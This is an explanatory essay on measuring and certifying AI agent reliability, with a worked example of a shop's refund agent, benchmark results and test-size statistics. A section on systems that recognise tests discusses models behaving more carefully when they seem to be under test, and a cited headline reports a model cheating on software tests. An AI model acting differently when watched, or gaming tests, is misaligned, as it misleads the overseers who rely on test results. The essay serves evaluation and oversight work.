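The FAA requires both a low calculated probability of catastrophe and a design in which no single failure can cause one. A manufacturer can't assume a miss rate for the pilots, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If a design depends on the crew responding to a warning, the manufacturer has to verify that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time.

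Industrial plants set targets for the protective equipment itself, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, a guide from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limit as one dangerous failure in 10 demands at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. If the pressure rose dangerously once a year, a level 3 valve would fail to stop it no more than once in 1,000 years on average.

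The shop could adopt this structure without the aviation figures. It could remove the agent's bulk refund tool, keep the $100 limit in the payment tool and pause the agent after 500 refunds in a day, compared with the 300 or so routine requests it normally handles. The agent could then wrongly pay out at most $50,000 a day. These controls are also easier to verify than the agent's judgement, because it would take millions of tests to show by testing alone that the agent misuses a tool less than once in a million requests.

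### Comparing the system with a person

Many people would accept an AI system that is as good as a person, but the standard then depends on which person. Under Lonkar's rule, a case should go to a person if the system's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the person's error rate, c is the cost of the person's time, and L is the loss from a wrong answer. The rule assumes that r does not depend on the system's answer.

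The shop should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the work, given the tools that person would have. For disputes, the specialist costs $20 and is right 95% of the time, so the agent would need to be right at least 93% of the time to replace her. To replace an average clerk who costs the same and is right 85% of the time, it would need only 83%. An improved agent that scored 90% could replace the clerk but not the specialist. If the specialist also had access to the courier's tracking system and reached 97%, the agent would need 95%.

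The comparison must also test the reviewer and the system on the same cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that sending a group of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. Suppose the shop's clerk, on her own, decides 90% of the conflicting and disputed requests correctly, and the agent decides 84% of them correctly. She is more accurate on those requests, even though her 90% is lower than the agent's 97.5% across all requests.

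The shop defined a correct decision as the one its senior staff would make after seeing the whole file. If two senior managers disagree about one dispute in ten, the correct decision in those disputes is unclear, and nobody can show that the agent meets a standard of 99.75% until the managers settle their disagreements.

The shop doesn't always need an agent to be as accurate as a person. Suppose a clerk charges $4 to decide a routine request and never makes a mistake, while an agent costs almost nothing to run. If each mistake costs the shop $40, the agent is cheaper as long as it is right more than 90% of the time. In other cases, matching a person's accuracy isn't enough. If an agent and a clerk each got only 60% of disputes right, neither would be fit to settle them. Even with equal error rates, the agent could do more harm than the clerk if it handled many more requests or made the same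 mistake in all of them.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some people think humans should make certain decisions however accurate the machine is. HSE acknowledges a similar view about physical risk, that some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits.

On this argument, someone who may lose a job, a home or their liberty because of a decision has a claim to be heard by a person who can change their mind and answer for the outcome. A system that reached the same verdict as a good judge 99.9% of the time would not satisfy that claim. Some decisions, such as whether to show mercy, may also have no correct answer, in which case there is no success rate to measure.

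The main reply is that human decisions harm people too. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10 in every 100 valid disability claims and a system would refuse 2. If the officials keep making the decisions, eight more people in every 100 are wrongly denied benefits, and those people might have preferred the more accurate decision. The experiments on reviewers also raise a practical objection. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't give claimants a hearing, even though a person formally made the decision.

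This reply is persuasive where people mainly want the right result, as they probably do with a routine refund. It is weaker for a criminal sentence, where the defendant is also entitled to a hearing. Anyone who reserves a decision for a person on these grounds should give that person the time and authority to reach a different answer from the system's.

The shop could apply the principle only to refusals, letting the agent pay routine refunds alone but asking the clerk to confirm each refusal. If the agent refuses a tenth of the 9,000 routine requests, these checks would cost $1,800 a month and nearly double the number of files the clerk reads. At $40 an error, the checks would save more than they cost only if more than 6.25% of the refusals were wrong, according to the break-even formula. A shop that paid for them anyway would do so because it thinks a person should look at a customer's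 request before the shop refuses it.

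## Testing across the conditions the system will meet

The agent may settle requests without review if it is right at least 93.75% of the time on routine requests, 95.8% when the records conflict and 99.75% on disputes. The shop can use these standards to work out how many requests it has to test. A test only estimates the agent's accuracy, so an agent that falls short of a standard can still do well on a small test by luck.

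### How many cases are enough

If an agent fails on a share f of the cases of some kind, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen cases all right is (1 − f)ⁿ. The shop wants an agent that falls short to pass no more than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of cases that the agent has to get right without a single failure:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

When f is small, this is close to 3/f. Engineers say that such a test shows "with 95% confidence" that the failure rate is below f. The 95% means that the test would pass an agent with a failure rate of f or more at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that an agent that passed has a failure rate below f, which also depends on how reliable such agents tend to be.

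| Kind of request | Highest failure rate allowed | Cases needed, with no failures | Requests needed if drawn at random from all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6.25% | 47 | 52 |
| Conflicting records | 4.17% | 71 | 888 |
| Disputed | 0.25% | 1,197 | 59,850 |

Disputes have the strictest standard and are the rarest kind of request. To find 1,197 of them by sampling all requests at random, the shop would have to go through about six months of requests, nine tenths of them routine. It should instead sample each kind separately, which takes 1,315 files in total. It would still need six months of records to find enough disputes, but its senior staff would have far fewer decisions to check.

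The shop's present agent would fail this test before finishing it. It decides 60% of disputes correctly, so it has a 92% chance of making a mistake within the first five, and one mistake is enough to fail. Showing that an agent is bad takes far fewer cases than showing that it is very good.

The shop must draw its test cases at random from those the agent will meet within its operating conditions, rather than use the ones staff happen to remember. The cases can vary in difficulty. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that test cases left over from earlier work are often distributed differently from the operating conditions. The shop should separately count the results of cases it picks on purpose, such as attacks and returns on days 30 and 31.

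A test that allows no failures is hard on good agents. The shop's agent gets 99% of routine requests right, well above the standard, but has only a 0.99⁴⁷ = 62% chance of getting 47 in a row. The shop can allow k failures if it tests more cases. It then needs the smallest n for which an agent with failure rate f would make k or fewer mistakes at most 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · fⁱ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

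Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For routine requests, this gives:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that an agent with a 99% success rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 62% |
| 1 | 75 | 83% |
| 2 | 99 | 92% |
| 3 | 122 | 97% |

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to choose n, the number of tests, by setting limits in advance on the risk of accepting a system that isn't good enough and the risk of rejecting one that is. If the shop wants at most a 10% chance of rejecting an agent that succeeds on 99% of routine requests, it should test 99 of them and allow up to two failures.

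The shop has to choose its plan before the test and keep to it. An agent that is right 93.75% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 47-case test. If the shop gives it a new set of cases each time it fails, the agent has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Developers may also have tuned a system to pass, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) accounts for this possibility. The shop should therefore keep its test cases away from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions.

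Some results justify neither a pass nor a fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates a confidence interval, which is a range of success rates compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". In one example, 50 trials against a threshold of 85% produce a range that starts at 78.9%, and the verdict is inconclusive. The shop could then test more cases, but only if it had planned a second stage from the start, because adding unplanned cases until the result looks good is another way of retaking the test.

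Rules of thumb for how many times to repeat a test can provide weaker evidence than they seem to. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends running each standard test ten times and requiring nine successes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would meet that requirement 38% of the time. For high-risk tests, such as those involving personal data, the paper recommends 50 runs without a failure. That result shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5.8%, but only on that one test, because all 50 runs repeat the same case.

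### Harms too rare to test for

For severe harms, the formula soon requires an impractical number of test requests. To show that the agent misuses its bulk refund tool less than once in a million routine requests, the shop would need about 3 million requests without a misuse, or nearly 28 years of traffic.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 275 million miles of driving would cause three deaths on average, and no deaths about 5% of the time. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with about 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

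Even good driverless cars will probably be in some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even farther. They concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before selling the cars, that the cars would cause fewer deaths or injuries than human drivers. For injuries, though, a few million miles might be enough if the cars performed perfectly.

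Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had almost reached the first of RAND's distances, but at that pace they would need about 43 more years to reach the second. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

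The evidence on injuries is much stronger. El Español reports that Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculated both figures itself and, according to Clubic, applied a 32% correction for unreported injuries. Without the correction, the human rate would still be about four times Waymo's.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. But Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, so a regulator there would have good reason to ask for the local figures.

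The miles also come from a limited set of conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows in these cities and that the comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the safety engineer Phil Koopman objects that such totals can understate unusual cases and traffic jams. The San Francisco power cut was an unusual case that also involved traffic jams, and it would barely affect an injury rate.

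### Running each case more than once

Even a large test can't show how much a system's results vary between attempts if it runs each case only once. Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness in how a language model picks its words, but some variation remains. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the way servers group requests and to rounding errors that depend on the order of the calculations.

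Two measures describe this variation. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. The other, pass^k, is the share that it solves in all k attempts. If p is the agent's success rate on a task and the attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 99.9%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^k) is 72.9%. A programmer who can check three drafts and keep the one that works may care most about pass@k. A refund request gets only one attempt, so the number of errors depends on the single-attempt success rate, but pass^k helps to show whether the errors keep falling on the same requests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends using pass^k, with three to five attempts, to decide whether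 to release an agent, and reporting it separately for each scenario.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports these measures for recent models. The researchers built 100 everyday tasks from more than 10 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. In each task, the agent works among files such as emails, calendars and receipts, some out of date or contradictory. Half the tasks have at least 188 files. In November 2026 the researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. One model couldn't run in one harness without changes to the harness, which left 59 model-harness pairs and 53,100 runs.

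On average across all the pairs, the agents passed 44.4% of single attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts 61.2% of the time and all three 28.2% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the best model, the figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%.

If every attempt by Astra had an independent 62.5% chance of success, it would have passed at least one of three attempts 94.7% of the time and all three 24.4% of the time. Its actual results differ because its failures cluster by task and configuration. It passed every time for about half of the combinations of task, harness and effort, failed every time for a quarter, and had mixed results for the remaining 26%.

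Failures are easier to manage when they are concentrated in certain requests than when they are spread across all of them. Suppose the refund agent's 10% error rate on conflicting records comes from one request in ten that it gets wrong every time. The shop may discover that these requests all involve the slow scanner and send them to the clerk. If instead the agent has a one in ten chance of getting any request wrong, no rule can pick out the bad ones. A test with one attempt per request gives a 90% success rate in both cases. With three attempts per request, the agent gets 90% of requests right every time in the first case and 72.9% in the second.

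The full results, with the lowest and highest scores that each model got in any harness, were:

| Model | Single attempts passed | Lowest harness | Highest harness | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 60.0% | 65.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 44.8% |
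| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 38.1% | 56.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 45.1% | 49.3% | 29.4% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 34.1% | 43.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 35.9% | 41.9% | 18.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 30.2% | 39.2% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 18.2% | 23.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 15.1% | 21.3% | 8.5% |

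The top three are too close to rank, since the 1.1 points between them amount to about one task in 100. They differ much more in price. An attempt cost an estimated $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with Astra.

The model mattered much more than the harness overall. Among the 11 models that ran in every harness, differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and differences between harnesses for 0.4%. The first figure is high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. Among the best five, differences between models accounted for 65.6% of the variation and differences between harnesses for 16.5%.

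The harness could still matter a lot for a particular model. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.6% of attempts in OpenAI's harness, Codex, but 53.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but 7.6 points behind it in Claude Code. A team that chose a model by its average score could therefore choose the wrong one for its own harness. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, the harness that ranked first, though OpenClaw led Pi by only 0.01 points.

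### Changing what should not matter

Repeating a task under identical conditions shows how much an agent's results vary. A perturbation test changes something that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as the wording of a request or the order of the columns in a table, and checks whether the agent still succeeds.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine both kinds of test in the study behind Princeton's reliability evaluation. They define 12 metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

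| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
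| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
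| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

On the outcome metric, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails every run, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. A high score therefore means little unless the agent is also accurate.

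The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Safety has a separate score, calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations and subtracting the result from 1. This score can also look reassuring, since an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.99.

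The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. They then ran each task with five rewordings, with altered data formats, and with tool and login faults injected at a probability of 0.2.

The slight rise in overall reliability came mainly from τ-bench, and reliability on GAIA barely improved. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled the injected faults and altered formats well, but some lost much more accuracy than others when the instructions were reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, but on GAIA it was no better than older models' at distinguishing successes from failures.

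Recent models also broke fewer rules. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the error our shop cares about most.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its finding of slow progress may not hold for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark.

A perturbation test can take little staff time, because the shop doesn't need to know the right answers. If the agent pays a refund when a customer writes "the lamp doesn't suit the room" and refuses it when the same customer writes "I don't like how the lamp looks", one of the two decisions must be wrong. The shop could run 1,000 reworded requests and have staff read only those where the decision changed. This would miss any request that the agent gets wrong in both versions.

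The shop also has to run the original wording twice. Suppose the decision changes on 7% of requests after a rewording, but also on 4% when the same wording is run again. Then only about 3 of the 7 points come from the wording, and better instructions about phrasing would not remove the other 4 or so.

### Grading the answers

A test can include the right cases and repeat them often enough but still give misleading results if the grading is poor. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group of friends and name the files it used to settle the budget and timing. One listing shows a restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it has a private party that evening. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed.

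The difference comes mostly from the requirement to name sources. An attempt passes only if it meets all nine criteria, and 331 attempts failed on that one alone. They got the same failing grade as an answer that sent everyone to the closed restaurant. The agents' success rate was 98% by the looser standard and 29% by the stricter one. The stricter standard is fair because the user had asked for the sources, but someone who only wanted a place to eat would prefer the looser one.

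Koc and colleagues also rescored their results without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding out-of-date information. Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 38.4%. Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses, and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth.

An agent can also break a safety rule while completing a task correctly. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time for a clinic appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry to the clinic. A single score for "task completed" would not separate the attempts that failed a safety criterion from the acceptable ones.

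An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. People who graded a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%), including 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. In a separate check, the automatic grading gave both a pass and a fail to 6 of 40 unchanged submissions when it graded them repeatedly.

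Such errors matter most when the standard is high. If s is the true success rate, a is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and b is the share of right answers that it fails, the measured success rate is:

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

In the ShellBench sample, a was 12/76 (16%) and b was 16/202 (8%). With a grader like this, the refund agent's 99% on routine requests would appear as 91.3%, below the 93.75% standard. Even a perfect agent would score only 92%, so no agent could show that it was fit to settle disputes. These rates are only illustrative, because the researchers did not choose the sample to represent all decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, the shop can avoid the problem by having a program compare the payment in the database with its senior staff's decision.

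A grading program can also check the wrong thing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable source. The grader checked the format of the results and the agent's account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records got the same score as correct ones, 0.987, and an empty file with a tidy log got 0.648.

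The harness in that test also handled the difficult steps, such as retrying after a fault and removing duplicates. As a result, a simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude models each scored 97.5. When the researchers gave those steps to the models and compared the results with the true records, eight models that had been impossible to tell apart scored between 0 and 0.974. GPT-4o had the fifth-best average but got nothing right on its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

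A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. On the corrected set, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. Their stated confidence also looked more realistic, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

### Systems that recognise a test

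All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use, which machines have not always done. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it.

A language model could behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. Test cases often look artificial, with customers called Jane Doe, round amounts of money and a database of five orders. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and developers have reported that some models' written reasoning included statements that they were probably being tested. If training mostly rewarded careful behaviour on artificial-looking cases, a model might be less careful on real ones. This would be a form of distribution shift and would not require any intention to deceive.

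Adding more test cases doesn't help, because the sample-size formulas apply to the failure rate in the test, and the rate in use may be higher. The shop can make the test harder to recognise by using real past requests with their complete records. It can also run a perturbation test, in which some copies of a request contain obvious signs of a test and others don't. If the agent follows the policy more closely when the signs are there, its test results overstate how well it follows the policy in use. If there is no difference, the shop has learned less, since the agent may have recognised every copy as a test.

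A better check is to have the agent decide live requests while only the clerk's decisions take effect. Senior staff can then grade a random sample of the agent's decisions and compare its success rate with its test result for the same kind of request. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the test was unrepresentative, but staff still wouldn't know whether the agent had recognised the test or the test cases differed from live requests in some other way.

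### How little developers publish

Good published tests from the agent's developer would save the shop a lot of work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, such as its tools, approval requirements and safety test results. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of the agents.

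Free Malaysia Today reports that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety results and that 23 had no information on third-party testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers relied on public information and gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index is also nearly a year old, and developers may have published more since.

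Even a full set of published results would cover only the developer's configuration, not the shop's. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after a configuration change. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds that a team should keep every test case that has exposed a failure and never drop one to make a new version pass. If the shop follows this advice, its test set will accumulate difficult requests, so it will need a fresh random sample of requests each time it wants to estimate the agent's success rate.

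## Predicting performance on cases that were not tested

The shop can estimate from a fresh random sample how often its agent succeeds on similar requests. It may also want to predict how the agent will do on requests that no sample contained, such as those from a country where it has not yet opened. No shop can test every combination of conditions, so predicting performance on the untested ones requires an assumption about what makes a request hard.

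### Ability and difficulty

Exam designers have the same problem. If two pupils sit different papers, the number of right answers doesn't show who is better, because one paper may have been harder. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

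p = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

This is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. With an ability one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and with three units it is 95%. The formula is simpler in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p), which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

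A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, and 99% means odds of 99. Fuller versions of the theory multiply the gap by a slope, because some questions separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply than others. They can also set a floor for guessing, such as 25% on a question with four options.

Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a program estimates both from a table of which test-takers got which questions right. It chooses the values that make those results most likely. Once it has estimated the difficulty of many questions, it can estimate a new test-taker's ability from answers to a few of them and use the curve to predict the results on the rest.

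The shop could try this with its three kinds of request. The curve depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the shop can set the difficulty of routine requests at 0. The agent gets 99% of those right, which gives it an ability of 4.60. It gets 90% of conflicting records and 60% of disputes right, so their difficulties are 2.40 and 4.19. Suppose the shop now tests a second agent on conflicting records alone, and it gets 95% right. That gives it an ability of 5.34, so the curve predicts that it will get 99.5% of routine requests and 76% of disputes right.

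If this is the agent that would have done better than the first at Christmas, its real success rates are 98% on routine requests and 85% on disputes. The curve predicts 43 errors a month on routine requests and 48 on disputes, but the agent would make 180 on routine requests and 30 on disputes. A single number for ability can't describe how the two agents compare, because the second is worse than the first at routine requests and better at disputes.

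### Rating what a task demands

One remedy is to use several abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, replaces the single difficulty with a profile of 18 demands, each with its own scale and a rubric describing the levels. *Scales++* (2025), a later paper, reuses 16 of these scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and "mind modelling", which means working out what other people think and want. In that paper, the language model GPT-4o reads each task and rates it from 0 to 5 on every scale.

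The system under test then attempts the rated tasks. On each scale, its success tends to fall as the demand rises, and the researchers take the level at which it succeeds half the time as its ability on that scale. They then train a separate program, called an assessor, on the ratings and results. Given the ratings of a new task, the assessor predicts whether the system will succeed.

A refund on five items bought with two discount codes might rate 3 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for mind modelling. A dispute over who broke a lamp might rate 0 and 4. An agent with abilities of 4 and 2 on the same scales should handle the refund but struggle with the dispute, because being good at arithmetic won't help it judge whether a customer is telling the truth.

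Ordinary item response theory can estimate a question's difficulty only after somebody has answered it, and the estimate depends on who answered. The shop needs difficulty ratings for requests it has not tested, and a rubric can provide them because it can be applied to questions that no system has attempted.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The assessor predicted individual results better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that the assessor was about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both now old models. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the models themselves succeeded. For example, a prediction that the refund agent would always succeed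 would be right 97.5% of the time but would identify none of its errors.

*Scales++* instead uses the ratings to choose a small set of benchmark questions from which to estimate a model's score on all of them. This is easier than predicting single results, because mistakes about individual questions can cancel out in an average. An accurate average doesn't show whether the model will make the right decision for a particular customer.

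The ratings also depend on what the rater can see. Two requests with the same text would get the same ratings even if only one had passed through the slow scanner in the warehouse. The ability estimates apply only to the configuration tested, so the shop would have to redo them after changing the harness.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty much more simply, by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from how long the model can work, because agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

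METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and a program can grade them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies on experts' estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

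ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope. The formula is an item response theory model that uses the logarithm of task length as the task's difficulty. The average slope in METR's original study was about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

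METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. For an 80% success rate, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives 4 hours. These two figures determine the whole curve. At 4 hours the odds of success are 4, and 16 hours is four times 4 hours, so the odds at any length t are simply 16 hours divided by t. For a 99% success rate the odds must be 99:

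16 hours / 99 ≈ 9.7 minutes

On this calculation, a model that completes two days' work half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. For other horizons, the general formula is:

h₉₉ = h₅₀ · (h₈₀ / h₅₀)^3.31

The exponent is ln 99 / ln 4. Small changes in the inputs make a large difference:

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 9.7 minutes |
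| 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 32 hours | 4 hours | 1.9 minutes |

In the last row, a longer 50% horizon gives a shorter 99% horizon because the 80% horizon is held fixed. This makes the curve flatter, so the success rate rises more slowly as tasks get shorter. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound on its 50% horizon, so its 99% horizon could be shorter than the one calculated from 16 hours.

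### Why the ends of the curve are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Even before Mythos Preview, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the long ones are more often guesses.

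Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds on at least 99% of short tasks takes 299 tasks of about the same length without a failure, which is more than METR had across all lengths. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and because the result would be sensitive to a few broken tasks.

The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Suppose instead that the model fails 2% of tasks however short they are, perhaps because it misreads an instruction. On the first row of the table, this would lower the 50% horizon from 16 hours to 15.4 and the 80% horizon from 4 hours to 3.6, changes far too small to notice in METR's data. But the model would never reach 99%, so it would have no 99% horizon. The 99% horizons of ten and four minutes are therefore illustrations of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability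 rises, not measurements.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, accounted for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

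However, the doubling time, which the original study put at about seven months since 2019, changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the rate of growth would be the same. The estimates are therefore more reliable for forecasting how fast AI is improving than for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a three-hour task, which depends on the length of the horizon itself.

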